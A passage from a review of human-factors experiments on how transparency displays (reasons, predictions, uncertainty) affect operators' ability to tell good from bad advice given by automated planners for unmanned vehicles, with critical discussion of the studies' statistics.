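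The students used tablets that added information to a live camera view, and each pair played once with each of four versions in random order:

- The basic version gave no information about the robots or the partner.
- The central version showed each robot's status and heading on the robot itself, along with the partner's commands.
- The peripheral version had panels at the edge of the screen that showed which robots and objects were in use, and a log of the partner's last three actions. A student could also lock an object to signal an intention to move it.
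- The mixed version combined the central and peripheral information.

After each game, the students rated their workload, trust, awareness of the situation, and understanding of their partner and the robots. They reported understanding their partner's intentions best with the mixed version and worst with the basic one. They also reported the least effort with the mixed version, although trust was highest with the peripheral version. These differences were statistically significant, but the differences in points were not (p = 0.135).

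With only nine pairs, the study could easily have missed a real improvement in performance. The pairs also got better from game to game, which may have masked the effect of the display. The students rated their own understanding, and Patel and colleagues did not check whether a student who felt sure of a partner's intentions was right about them.

Operators may not want to see their colleagues' intentions all the time. Participants in the IMPACT study disagreed about whether the task list should include a teammate's tasks, but all wanted to be able to look them up. The redesigned list keeps those tasks in columns that the operator can open or hide.

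### Drones that explain their own decisions

Some vehicles change their plans without asking, so the operator learns of the new intent only afterwards. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) studies this with DroneResponse, a system for emergency searches with several small drones. For example, if a drone's software detects mist, the drone flies lower and slower, and the screen reports the mist, the change and the reason for it.

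The researchers first showed recordings of simulated missions to 26 students on a drone software course. When several events happened at once, 83% of the students could not understand or check them all. The researchers then moved a short note of each event and the drone's response beside the drone on the map. They showed the detailed explanation, now with pictures from the drone's camera, only for decisions in which the drone had low confidence.

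In the main study, 78 crowd workers with no drone expertise each watched one of five videos, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. Each video lasted about 90 seconds. The researchers paused it after a drone gave an explanation and asked viewers what was happening. In two of the videos, two drones acted at the same time and one of them had misinterpreted its surroundings. With brief explanations, 64% of the crowd workers understood what both drones were doing, compared with 48% with detailed ones. This favours brief explanations, but only about 16 workers watched each video, so the difference is two or three people.

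In another video, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to track it. Most crowd workers (87.5%) knew what the drone was doing, but on average they answered only 23% of the questions about the situation correctly. Five of the seven experts also believed there was a person. When a drone correctly reported mist in a different video, the crowd workers scored 62.5%.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations worsened automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine reports without question. Their study cannot establish this because every video included explanations, so there was no comparison. The footage may also have been harder to interpret in the video with the false person, which drew ten of the 15 complaints about recognizing objects. The study does show that people can understand a drone's intent and still miss the mistake behind it, although participants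 only watched recordings and could not take control to look more closely.

### Wrong goals and wrong facts

Showing intent is most useful when the automation has misinterpreted what the operator wants. *SHRIMP* (2026), a study of household robots that carried out tasks such as setting a table, compared an interface with no visible plan to one that let people see and edit the robot's steps. Participants rated the interface with the visible plan as more transparent, and they used the list of steps to see how the plan differed from what they had intended. An operator could also catch the missing cove by checking the vehicles' planned steps.

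*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes a working display for an experimental agent. It would show each aircraft's planned path and the instructions ready to be issued, but the agent's reasoning only if the controller asks for it. Controllers could use the paths to check that the aircraft would stay far enough apart. The designers have not yet tested the display with controllers.

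A display of intent can also show a problem the automation has detected. In one of the DroneResponse videos, a blinking icon drew attention to a request for manual control from a drone with a mechanical failure. Six of the seven experts noticed and said they would have taken over.

But showing intent does not warn the operator of a mistake the automation has not detected. In one recording from the student exercise, a drone followed a ball that it had classified as a person. Its goal was to find people, its plan was to track anyone it found, and its next action was to follow the ball. The operator would have approved of all this if the ball had been a person. To catch the error, the operator had to look at the camera picture and see a ball.

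## Showing reasons and predicted outcomes

An automated planner's reasons are the factors behind its recommendation and the weight given to each. If the screen shows why a drone is following a ball, for example, the operator at least knows what to check. A predicted outcome is the planner's forecast of what will happen if the operator follows the recommendation.

The displays in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Barnes and colleagues, 2020) included both reasons and predicted outcomes. Bhaskara quotes one of the reasons, "Hawk is the fastest UAV" (an unmanned aircraft), and the matching prediction, "It is expected that Hawk will arrive the quickest". The prediction can be wrong even when the reason is true, for example if Hawk starts farther away or has to fly around a storm. An operator can check the reason against their knowledge of the vehicles and the prediction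 against their knowledge of the situation.

Predictions usually depend on information the planner lacks, such as how thick the fog will be or how long a search will take. Several early experiments displayed this uncertainty about the environment as a separate item. It differs from the planner's confidence in its recommendation. On the coast, the planner might be unable to predict whether fog will slow the boat by two minutes or ten, yet have high confidence that the aircraft is faster.

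### Reasons and uncertainty in a base-defence task

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-UxV Management*, tested showing operators a planner's reasons and uncertainty as part of the research for IMPACT, the control station built around plays. Each participant directed two aircraft, two ground vehicles and two boats. Before each mission, they watched the vehicles' positions and status and received four short messages, such as patrol reports, news about a vehicle or instructions from the commander, two of which mattered for the mission. The planner then recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a backup, and the participant chose between them.

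The planner was wrong in three of every eight missions because it lacked outside information, such as a change in what the commander wanted. Participants had that information in their messages, so they could catch the error if they read carefully.

Everyone completed eight missions with each of three displays:

- The first gave only the plan, for example that a certain boat should search a certain sector.
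- The second added reasons. A text box described how speed, coverage, the vehicles' capabilities and the environment affected the choice, and the wedges of a pie chart represented the same factors by size and colour.
- The third added uncertainty. A wedge or a vehicle icon became transparent where the planner lacked information, and a line of text, such as the sentence about fog, described the gap.

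Bhaskara gives the results for the two fuller displays and the improvement at each step. In the table below, the figures for the first display come from subtracting those improvements, and the last column combines the two rates for five correct and three incorrect recommendations.

| Display | Correct advice accepted | Incorrect advice rejected | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
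| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

When participants saw only the plan, they were right little more often than the 63% they would have scored by accepting every plan. Adding reasons made them significantly more likely both to accept good plans and to reject bad ones. If the reasons had only made people more agreeable, they would have rejected bad plans less often, so participants must have become better at telling good plans from bad ones.

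Showing uncertainty did not significantly change how often participants accepted correct advice (the difference was two points), but it significantly increased how often they rejected incorrect advice. Each participant saw only three bad plans with each display, so on average they accepted about 0.6 bad plans instead of one.

The benefit of showing uncertainty is surprising, since a sentence like the one about fog gives the operator so little to act on. Perhaps any sign of doubt made participants go back to their messages, in which case almost any warning would work. Or the notes may have pointed to gaps in the planner's information that the messages filled. For example, a participant who has just received a fog report and then reads a note that lists the fog as uncertain can tell that the planner never had the report. In that case, the note has to identify the right gap. The experiment cannot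 distinguish between these explanations because none of its displays gave a general warning.

Participants also rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7. Their trust in the planner's analysis of information did not differ between displays. Mercado and colleagues had expected this, because the supporting information was always accurate. Trust in the planner's suggestions was higher with the fullest display than with the plan alone. Trust with the display that added only reasons did not differ significantly from trust with either of the other two.

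That rise in trust is hard to interpret, because the planner was wrong equally often with every display. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* suggests that people may trust an unreliable agent more when it shows where it is uncertain, because they believe it can identify its limits. They would then be trusting the warnings more than the recommendations. But the questionnaire covered the planner's suggestions and decisions in general, so it could not separate trust in the warnings from trust in the recommendations.

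Participants found both fuller displays more usable than the plan alone. Neither their workload ratings nor their response times differed significantly between displays. Earlier research had found that transparency made people slower and busier, so Mercado and colleagues presented their result as evidence that transparency can improve decisions without slowing people down or adding to their workload.

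### Predictions with and without uncertainty

Mercado and colleagues' fullest display included both predictions and uncertainty, so it was unclear which had helped. Stowers and colleagues separated the two in a similar task with 53 students. They also moved the planner's explanation from the map to a panel below it that used text and sliding bars.

The simplest display showed both plans and explained the reasons for them, including how heavily the planner weighted time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage. The next added predictions of how well each plan would do on those four measures. The fullest also showed which information was uncertain and what assumptions the planner used in its place.

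Bhaskara and *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* both describe the displays this way. The abstract of the 2020 paper by Stowers and colleagues instead lists basic information, then reasons, then uncertainty, which was the arrangement Mercado and colleagues used. The two longer descriptions are probably right, since Bhaskara quotes the wording of the predictions.

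Students accepted more of the correct advice and rejected more of the incorrect advice when the display showed reasons, predictions and uncertainty than when it showed reasons alone. Both differences were significant, so their total accuracy improved too. But this comparison cannot separate the effect of predictions from that of uncertainty. According to Bhaskara, students accepted correct advice least often with reasons alone, more often when predictions were added, and most often when uncertainty was added as well. Each addition may therefore have helped a little, but the best evidence for this is the order of three averages, which is weak. The experiment also cannot show what reasons contribute, because every display included them.

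The students found the display with predictions the most usable and the one with uncertainty the least usable, but they made their best decisions with the uncertainty display. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2016) likewise report in *Intelligent Agent Transparency*, an earlier paper on the interface, that performance improved when the display included uncertainty, while usability seemed to fall. A designer who chose between these displays by asking users which they preferred would probably not have picked the one that led to the best decisions.

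The results for trust were also mixed. Students trusted the planner's analysis most when they saw its uncertainty, but trusted its suggestions most when they saw predictions without uncertainty. The second result seems reasonable for a planner that is often wrong. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) summarizes two studies with much the same pattern, in which trust increased as the display revealed more, but adding uncertainty did not increase it further.

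Unlike Mercado and colleagues, Stowers and colleagues found that the fullest display made people slower. They attribute the delay to the extra reading and consider it a small drawback. Workload ratings did not rise significantly, so the students may have taken the time they needed. An operator with half a minute for each decision might not have enough time.

### What predictions do for understanding

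People can make better decisions without understanding the planner. Selkowitz and colleagues tested understanding directly with the Autonomous Squad Member, the robot that accompanies soldiers on foot. Participants watched a simulated environment for threats while monitoring the robot through its display. When the robot met an obstacle, the simulation stopped and participants answered questions about the robot's status, reasoning and predicted outcomes.

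Each participant used four displays. The simplest showed the robot's state and surroundings, the second added the main reason for its current action, and the third added predictions. Red blocks, for example, showed the robot's predicted use of a resource. The fourth used half-transparent blocks for amounts the robot might use.

People answered questions about both the robot's reasoning and its future better when the display showed predictions as well as reasons. The effect was modest. Figures in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* imply that the display accounted for about 6% of the variation in scores. Some of the improvement is unsurprising, because people should do better on questions about a robot's predictions after seeing them. The improvement on questions about reasoning is more interesting, because the simpler display already gave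 the reason. Knowing what the robot expected to happen may have made it easier to see why the reason mattered.

According to Bhaskara, scores with the fullest display, which added information about uncertainty, did not differ significantly from scores with any other display. This appears to conflict with Mercado and colleagues' result, but the tasks were different. Their participants had to decide whether to accept a plan, and a note about uncertainty could prompt them to check it. Selkowitz and colleagues' participants had no recommendation to accept or reject, so they had less use for such a note.

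Predictions did not always improve people's choices. Bhaskara also reviews two experiments in which Wright and colleagues asked people to guide a team of soldiers between checkpoints while using as few resources as possible. One display coloured the routes by the time or energy they required. Another added reasons, and a third added a bar graph of how each choice would affect resources over the whole mission. Total resource use did not differ between the displays in either experiment.

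The second of these experiments gave the team a robot that needed fuel and battery power. People who saw no reasons used the most fuel, but those who saw predictions used significantly more than those who saw only reasons. Battery use did not differ. People who saw reasons or predictions spent longer at each checkpoint. The fuel result is one difference among several measures, so it is weak evidence that the predictions did harm, but neither experiment gave any sign that they helped.

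### The convoy experiments

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) provides the most detailed evidence that extra information can do harm. Participants supervised a convoy of a crewed vehicle, an unmanned ground vehicle and an unmanned aircraft as it moved through a simulated city. A software agent called RoboLeader recommended a detour whenever the convoy approached a possible hazard.

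Icons on the map marked the hazards, and command sent messages saying whether each one was real or had cleared. The participant therefore had all the information needed to judge RoboLeader's advice. For example, if RoboLeader recommended a detour around fog that command had reported gone, the right choice was to keep the convoy on its route.

Participants also watched camera pictures for threats and answered questions from command at the same time, with a new message arriving about every 30 seconds. They had 15 seconds to acknowledge each recommendation, but the simulation then paused until they decided. Each person completed three missions of about half an hour, with 18 recommendations in all, 12 correct and six incorrect.

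Wright and colleagues ran two experiments with 60 people each and divided each group equally among three versions of RoboLeader's messages. One version gave only the recommendation. Another added the reason, such as dense fog or a possible roadside bomb. The third also stated how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the report. In the first experiment, participants saw hazards only on their present route. In the second, the map also showed hazards on the detour, and the longer messages listed the hazards on both routes and rated the importance of each as high, medium or low.

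| RoboLeader's message | First experiment: bad advice accepted (of 6) | First experiment: good advice rejected (of 12) | Second experiment: bad advice accepted (of 6) | Second experiment: good advice rejected (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 3.75 |
| With the reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 3.80 |
| With the reason and its age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 3.10 |

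In the first experiment, a few words of explanation cut the acceptance of bad advice by about two-thirds. Adding the age of the report undid most of the improvement. Both differences were statistically significant, but the differences in rejecting good advice were not.

Individual participants varied widely around these averages. Eight participants accepted all six bad recommendations, and six of those eight had seen no reasons. Seventeen accepted none, and 15 of those had seen reasons, with or without the age of the report. So the reasons may have worked mainly by stopping some people from accepting everything, rather than by making everyone slightly more careful.

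The effect on total accuracy was smaller, because two-thirds of the recommendations were correct and people accepted nearly all of those anyway. Out of 18 decisions, participants made an average of 14.1 correctly with no reasons, 15.7 with reasons, and 14.7 with reasons and the age of those reasons. The gain from adding reasons narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053), and the drop from adding their age was not significant.

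People who saw only the reason used RoboLeader's advice best but gave it the lowest average trust rating, 54.4 on a scale from 12 to 84. People who also saw the age of the report gave it the highest, 61.6, and the difference was significant. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the display that produced the best decisions also produced the most trust in the planner's suggestions.

### Why the age of a report might do harm

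Wright and colleagues think that the age of the report confused participants because its meaning was unclear, and that participants responded by deferring to RoboLeader. The researchers had explained what the number was but not how to use it, so participants had to work out for themselves whether a report was still current. After four hours, a report of fog may well be out of date, but a report of a roadside bomb may not be.

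This explanation is plausible, but nobody asked the participants what they thought the number meant or whether it confused them. Wright and colleagues inferred the confusion from the same decisions they used it to explain. They also acknowledge that people may have used the number differently depending on their own experience.

They also suggest that the extra information overloaded people and left them out of touch with the task. But the extra information was a single number, which is very little to read, and the measurements give this explanation little support. In the first experiment, overall workload ratings did not differ significantly between the versions, and people who saw the age of the report felt less time pressure and less frustration than those who saw only the reason. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload*, conclude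 that the ambiguous detail increased effort. However, in the first experiment of the 2017 report, average effort was 71 out of 100 with the reason and 72 with the reason and its age.

Wright and colleagues treated unusually quick decisions as a possible sign of complacency, meaning that a person relies on the automation without checking it. But decision times in the first experiment do not settle whether people were complacent. Although people who saw only the reason accepted bad advice least often, they were the fastest when they did accept it, taking about six seconds on average. People who also saw the age of the report took about eight seconds, roughly as long as people who saw no reasons.

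Another possibility is that people shifted their attention from the route decisions to their surroundings. Those who saw the age of the report answered questions about their surroundings better than those who saw only the reason, and Wright and colleagues suspect that their route decisions suffered as a result. However, if they had been watching their surroundings more closely, one might also expect them to have spotted more threats in the camera pictures, and they did not.

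The second experiment only weakly supports any harmful effect. People again accepted bad advice most often when they saw the age of the report, but the differences were not significant. Total scores were almost the same with all three versions, at 13.2 to 13.4 correct decisions out of 18. But people spotted significantly fewer threats with the longest messages, which is a better sign of overload than anything in the first experiment.

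### When the operator already has more information

Reasons had almost no effect in the second experiment, perhaps because the map already showed the hazards on both routes. Without reasons from RoboLeader, people with this fuller map accepted only one bad recommendation out of six, compared with more than three in the first experiment, so there was less misuse for reasons to prevent.

But with the fuller map, people who saw no reasons also rejected nearly four of the 12 good recommendations, compared with fewer than one in the first experiment, and their total score was slightly lower. They were more sceptical of RoboLeader but no better at deciding when it was right. People who saw reasons rejected just as many good recommendations. The two experiments had different participants, so a comparison between them is less reliable than a comparison within either one.

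Reasons may also help some people more than others. In the second experiment, people whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency caught fewer of RoboLeader's errors than others did when they saw its reasons, but not when they saw only its recommendation. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* suggests adapting the amount of explanation to the operator and to what the operator already knows. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from splitting 20 people into two groups of about ten, and the same questionnaire did not predict who would catch the errors in the first experiment.

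### Content or quantity

Much of the case for transparency in this field began with these experiments, but later ones, including the Australian experiments with two-vehicle missions, qualify it. One weakness of the early studies is that each fuller display added information to everything on the simpler one. When people did better with a fuller display, the cause could have been the reasons it showed or just having more to look at before deciding.

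The form of the information changed too. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, the second display added both a text box and a chart, so a reader might have learned from one while ignoring the other. In Stowers and colleagues' experiment, the predictions put figures for the two plans side by side, which could have made the plans easier to compare even if the students ignored that the figures were forecasts.

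The convoy experiments give some evidence that content matters. In the first one, a reason of two or three words made a large difference, and other phrases of that length probably would not all have done the same. Adding the age of the report then made decisions worse, so more information is not always better. But people had one more item to consider and also did not know how to use it, and either could have caused the harm. If RoboLeader had instead reported that its information was "probably out of date", the message would have been just as long but easier to use, and the harm might have disappeared.

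To separate the effect of what operators are shown from the effect of how much they are shown, an experiment would have to replace one kind of information with another instead of adding to it. One group could see a reason, another a prediction, and a third an irrelevant fact about the vehicles, all of the same length. If the third group did as well as the others, the benefit would have come from making people pause. If the group with predictions did as well as the group with reasons, a designer with room for only one line could show the prediction instead of the reason.

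## Whether operators can tell good advice from bad

If operators accept more good recommendations after a planner's display changes, they may have become better at judging the advice or just more willing to agree with it. If they are just more willing to agree, they will also accept more bad recommendations. The hit rate, which is the share of good recommendations they accept, rises in both cases, so it isn't enough on its own to tell which happened.

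### Measuring discrimination and agreement

Signal detection theory separates the two with a pair of measures, d' for discrimination and c for agreement bias:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The false alarm rate is the share of bad recommendations that the operator accepts, or 100% minus the correct rejection rate. The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%.

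An operator who accepts good and bad advice at the same rate has a d' of 0, and d' grows as the two rates move apart. An operator's c is 0 when the share of bad advice they accept equals the share of good advice they reject. A negative c means the operator leans towards agreeing.

Suppose a planner gives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are correct. A new display raises the hit rate from 88% to 92%, but the correct rejection rate falls from 72% to 67%.

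| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (of 80) | 70.4 | 73.6 |
| Correct advice rejected (of 80) | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| Incorrect advice rejected (of 20) | 14.4 | 13.4 |
| Incorrect advice accepted (of 20) | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| Right choices (of 100) | 84.8 | 87.0 |
| d' | 1.76 | 1.84 |
| c | −0.30 | −0.48 |

With the new display, the operator makes about two more right choices and is slightly better at telling good advice from bad, but also accepts one more bad recommendation. The display prevents 3.2 rejections of good advice for each extra bad recommendation the operator accepts, so it is an improvement only if accepting bad advice does less than 3.2 times as much harm as rejecting good advice.

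In the coastal example, the boat needs 15 minutes to reach the walker. Rejecting the aircraft when it would take 12 minutes delays help by three minutes, as does accepting it when the squall will slow it to 18. Because the two delays are equal, the new display is better. But if the squall could bring the aircraft down, accepting bad advice might do far more than 3.2 times as much harm as rejecting good advice, and the old display would be safer. Laboratory missions with two vehicles rarely capture this difference, because either mistake only sends the worse vehicle.

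The break-even point also depends on the planner's reliability. If the planner were right on 95 missions out of 100 and the operator's rates stayed the same, the new display would prevent 3.8 rejections of good advice and let through only 0.25 more errors. It would then be worth using as long as accepting an error did less than about 15 times as much harm as rejecting good advice.

An operator can make more right choices without getting better at telling good advice from bad. With the old display's d' of 1.76 but a stronger bias towards agreeing (c = −0.79), an operator would accept 95% of the good advice and 46% of the bad. They would make about 87 right choices, as many as with the new display, while accepting nine of the planner's 20 errors. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, an operator with this d' can do no better with a planner that is right four times out of five. Some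 bias towards agreeing is therefore sensible, but it becomes a problem when accepting bad advice is more serious than rejecting good advice.

### The Australian vehicle-selection task

Much of the evidence on whether operators can tell good advice from bad comes from one task, which psychologists at the University of Western Australia developed in consultation with Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group (DST Group). DST Group also contributed A$24,190 to the university's 2018–2020 project, *Investigating automation transparency effects on UXV command and control*. DST Group (2019) planned further research to produce guidelines for designing transparent displays and for testing them in realistic simulations with Australian Defence Force operators.

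The participants have mostly been students, who choose between two vehicles by their weighted scores for time, discoverability and fuel. Lower scores are better. Each mission goes as follows:

1. The student sees a map with the search area, the two vehicles and their scores, and a line marking each vehicle's route. The vehicles may be aircraft, ground vehicles or boats.
2. Four yellow symbols on the map mark environmental factors, such as rain or traffic. Each symbol shows which score the factor changes and by how much. A factor counts only if it lies on a vehicle's route, and the student should ignore the rest. A text window lists the same factors.
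3. The planner, which the researchers call the Recommender, proposes one vehicle as Plan A and offers the other as Plan B.
4. The student picks a plan within a time limit, which has ranged from 24 to 60 seconds.

The sparser display shows only the planner's weights, so to catch a mistake the student has to adjust the scores for the environmental factors and check whether the adjusted scores favour Plan A. The fuller display adds a bar for each adjusted score. Symbols above the bar show which factors the planner counted, with the amount it added or subtracted for each. A green outline marks the better bar in each pair, and a table labels each vehicle "better" or "poorer" on each score.

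Suppose that time counts for 80%, the aircraft's time score is 12, the boat's is 15, and rain on the aircraft's route adds 6, so the boat is the right choice. If the planner omits the rain, the aircraft's bar will read 12, with no rain symbol above it. If the planner includes the rain but adds only 2, the symbol will appear with the wrong number and the bar will read 14. In both cases the planner recommends the aircraft. If it adds 4, the bar will read 16, which is still wrong, but the planner will correctly recommend the boat. The researchers plant harmless errors like this one among the correct recommendations.

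### When transparency did not help

Some experiments on choosing between vehicles found no improvement from transparency, and one found harm: *Effect of automation transparency in the management of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues, 2021). As Tatasciore and colleagues summarize it, people with a more transparent planner became more inclined to agree with it, rejected less of its bad advice and were worse at telling good advice from bad (a lower d'). The operator in the illustration above also accepts more errors, but discriminates slightly better.

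Tatasciore and colleagues infer that people may not always study the planner's reasons closely enough to check its advice. That would explain why a fuller display fails to help, but not fully why the display would do harm. Perhaps participants took the presence of reasons as a sign that the advice was sound, which would fit the research on over-reliance that the National Academies cite.

In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) directly measured how often people checked automated advice. Participants chose vehicles for missions with the help of a fallible planner, and could pay to check its advice with a calculator. The group with the more transparent planner checked less often than the other group and did not make more accurate decisions.

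Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit. Accuracy did not improve, but with the more transparent planner people paid for fewer checks and did not spend extra time on high-risk decisions. Their reading is fair if the display answered the questions people would have used the calculator to answer. The result is much less reassuring if the aim was to help people catch more of the planner's errors.

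The same experiment suggests that people can catch more errors when they have more reason to check. When a wrong choice carried a larger financial penalty, participants checked more often and rejected more of the bad advice, but they also reported a higher workload. This effect may not be reliable, because Tatasciore and colleagues increased the penalty in the same way in the first of their 2025 experiments and found no difference in how accurately students used the advice.

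### Six experiments combined

Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of their experiments that used the vehicle-selection task, and this analysis is the best summary of the Australian work. Two of the six were new and came from the same paper, which mainly tested whether students should choose their own display. The analysis gave more weight to experiments with more precise results and allowed the true effect to differ between experiments.

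With the fuller display, students accepted more of the good advice and had a higher d'. They also made correct decisions faster, rated their workload lower, and gave the planner higher ratings for trust and usability. But they did not reject significantly more of the bad advice, and they were more inclined to agree with the planner.

In their 2024 experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues found that the fuller display helped students tell good advice from bad, raising average d' from 1.81 to 2.15. Students did not catch more errors, however, because the display also made them readier to accept advice, moving c from −0.25 to −0.39. For a typical student, the change in c alone would have lowered the correct rejection rate by about five percentage points, and the improvement in d' made up for that loss. Both changes raised the hit rate for good advice.

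The two newest experiments gave weaker results than the earlier four. In the first of the new ones, with 73 students, the hit rate rose from 88% to 92% and c moved from −0.30 to −0.48, with no significant change in d'. The students seem mostly to have agreed with the advice more often. The researchers suspect two features of the design reduced the benefit. Students had six seconds to study the weights and the environmental factors before any advice appeared, and the sparser and fuller displays alternated at random, which may have made it harder to learn to use the fuller one.

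The second experiment removed both features. The overall comparison of d' across its three display conditions was still not significant (p = 0.07), although d' was higher with the fuller display than with the sparser one when the two were compared directly. The benefit may also take practice to appear. Students using the two displays discriminated equally well in the first 50 missions, but those with the fuller display did better in the last 50. Each comparison was between different students, only about 60 in all, so the evidence for a practice effect is suggestive at best.

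Correct rejection rates are also much less precise than hit rates. In the second experiment, each student saw 40 good recommendations but only ten bad ones with each display, so a modest improvement in catching errors would have been hard to detect. The 2024 experiment had more students and more bad recommendations, so it was more likely to detect one, but the correct rejection rate rose by only one percentage point. A large benefit in this task therefore seems unlikely.

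The correction for perfect rates slightly inflates d' for people who accept everything. The value of z for 100% is infinite, so the researchers replace a perfect rate with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of recommendations of that kind. A student who accepts all 40 good and all ten bad recommendations has a hit rate of 98.75% and a false alarm rate of 95%, which gives a d' of about 0.6 instead of 0. Most students rejected far too much bad advice for the correction to explain the overall result, but d' is a poor guide to anyone who accepts nearly everything.

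The choice of experiments matters more. All four earlier experiments in the analysis found a higher d' with the fuller display, so the analysis cannot have included the 2021 experiment by Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues, in which d' fell. It probably also left out the one by Loft and colleagues, since transparency did not make decisions more accurate there. Loft is an author of all three papers. Tatasciore and colleagues write that such analyses should include all results, "not just the positive cases", and they did include their own two disappointing experiments.

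There may be a good reason to leave out the older studies, such as differences in the task. But without them, the combined result describes how well one kind of display works in one task. It probably overstates how much transparency helps people tell good advice from bad across all tasks where they choose between vehicles.

### Why bad advice still gets through

The fuller display may explain why students accept more good advice without rejecting more bad advice. Students can find every error by comparing the symbols above the bars with those on the map. But when the planner recommends the wrong vehicle, the graph still shows that vehicle with a short bar, a green outline and the label "better", so the bad advice looks correct to students who read only the graph. Reading only the graph works well and saves time when the planner is right.

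This would also explain an earlier result from the same laboratory. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), a fuller display stopped people from rejecting more good advice when the planner was less reliable, but they still accepted more bad advice when it was highly reliable. People who expect a planner to be right may see little point in comparing the graph with the map.

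Telling people to check the automation's advice does not seem to be enough to help them judge it. In Tatasciore and Loft's *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), some students received feedback when their trust in the planner was inappropriate, with instructions to take their time and check the display carefully. Students again used the advice more accurately with the fuller display, but the feedback did not improve accuracy further.

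Some people may be unable to make the comparison quickly enough even if they try. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) used a vehicle-selection task with no, medium or high transparency and related the results to attention control, the ability to concentrate on what matters and ignore distractions. More transparency helped participants with higher attention control to use the advice accurately but did not help those with lower attention control. A fuller display could therefore improve average performance even though some operators gain nothing from it. Those operators might need a simpler display or more training, and reminding them to be careful would probably not help much.

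Better discrimination and more agreement also occurred together outside the Australian vehicle task. In *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain* (Chan, 2017), 27 people identified objects at sea with help from software that was right 70% of the time. The software made mistakes because it lacked information, such as readings from the ship's radar. When it was more transparent, participants were better at telling its correct identifications from its wrong ones (a higher d'), but they were also more inclined to accept its identifications, and they trusted it more.

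Participants also took longer to reject bad advice, but no longer to accept good advice. Participants who disagree with well-explained advice have to decide where the explanation went wrong, a step they can skip if they agree. An operator with half a minute may not have time for that step.

The base-defence experiment by Mercado and colleagues is the main exception. Participants rejected more bad plans with each fuller display, and did not become more inclined to agree. Calculated from the average rates, d' rises from about 0.8 to 2.1, while c stays between roughly −0.2 and −0.3.

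Several differences could explain the contrast. With the simplest display, Mercado and colleagues' participants caught little more than half of the errors, which left plenty of room to improve. Their planner was also wrong more often than the Australian one, so they had good reason to be suspicious. Finally, their fullest display marked where the planner lacked information, whereas in the Australian task a wrong score looks exactly like a right one, and the only clue to an overlooked factor is a missing symbol. Marking the gaps might help operators reject bad advice, but the two tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

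### Information without a recommendation

If a recommendation tempts operators to agree, software could instead present the same information and let them choose. In the coastal example, it would list the vehicles, their arrival times and the weather on each route, without recommending the aircraft.

The argument for this is that people pay attention to information when they expect it to be useful. An operator who already has a recommended answer has less reason to study the information behind it, and so is less likely to notice a fault. Without a recommendation, the operator has to use the information to reach a decision and will probably examine it more carefully. Some researchers add that recommendations reduce people's sense that the decision is theirs. Computational models of advice-taking also provide evidence that people hold back choices that conflict with a recommendation.

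In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this argument with 142 students. Each student completed 60 vehicle-selection missions with recommendations and 60 without. One group saw only the map, the scores and the weights. A second group also saw bars showing the software's adjusted scores, and a third saw the bars and how the software had calculated the scores. The software recommended the right vehicle on 82.5% of missions, but even then its information was sometimes faulty.

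After each choice, students who saw the bars had three seconds to say whether the information in them was accurate. The researchers used these answers to measure how closely students had examined the information, separately from whether they had picked the right vehicle.

| | Without recommendations | With recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Right choices, all students | 85% | 89% |
| Right choices, students with extra information | 86% | 91% |
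| Correct judgements of whether the information was accurate | 94% | 93% |
| Average time for a correct choice, all students | 17.4 seconds | 16.1 seconds |

The results give some evidence that recommendations weaken scrutiny. Students were significantly better at judging the information when they had no recommendation, but only by one percentage point, or less than one mission in a block of 60. Without recommendations, students who had the extra information also reported a higher workload than those who did not, which suggests that they were working through it.

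The closer scrutiny did not lead to better choices. Students chose the right vehicle more often with recommendations than without. When they had recommendations, those who also saw extra information did better than those who did not, by about half a standard deviation, but the extra information made no significant difference without recommendations.

Gegoff and colleagues conclude that extra information improved choices only when it accompanied a recommendation, which is a little stronger than their data support. The benefit of information was significant with recommendations and not significant without them, but the direct test of whether the benefit differed between the two conditions was not significant (p = 0.28). The researchers had predicted that information would help more without recommendations, and they found no sign of this. Recommendations did improve choices overall.

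The recommendations probably helped because the students and the software made different mistakes. Students chose correctly 86% of the time in practice missions without any help, and the software was right 82.5% of the time, yet students who had both its recommendations and the extra information reached 91%. A recommendation that conflicts with a student's own answer gives the student a reason to check both.

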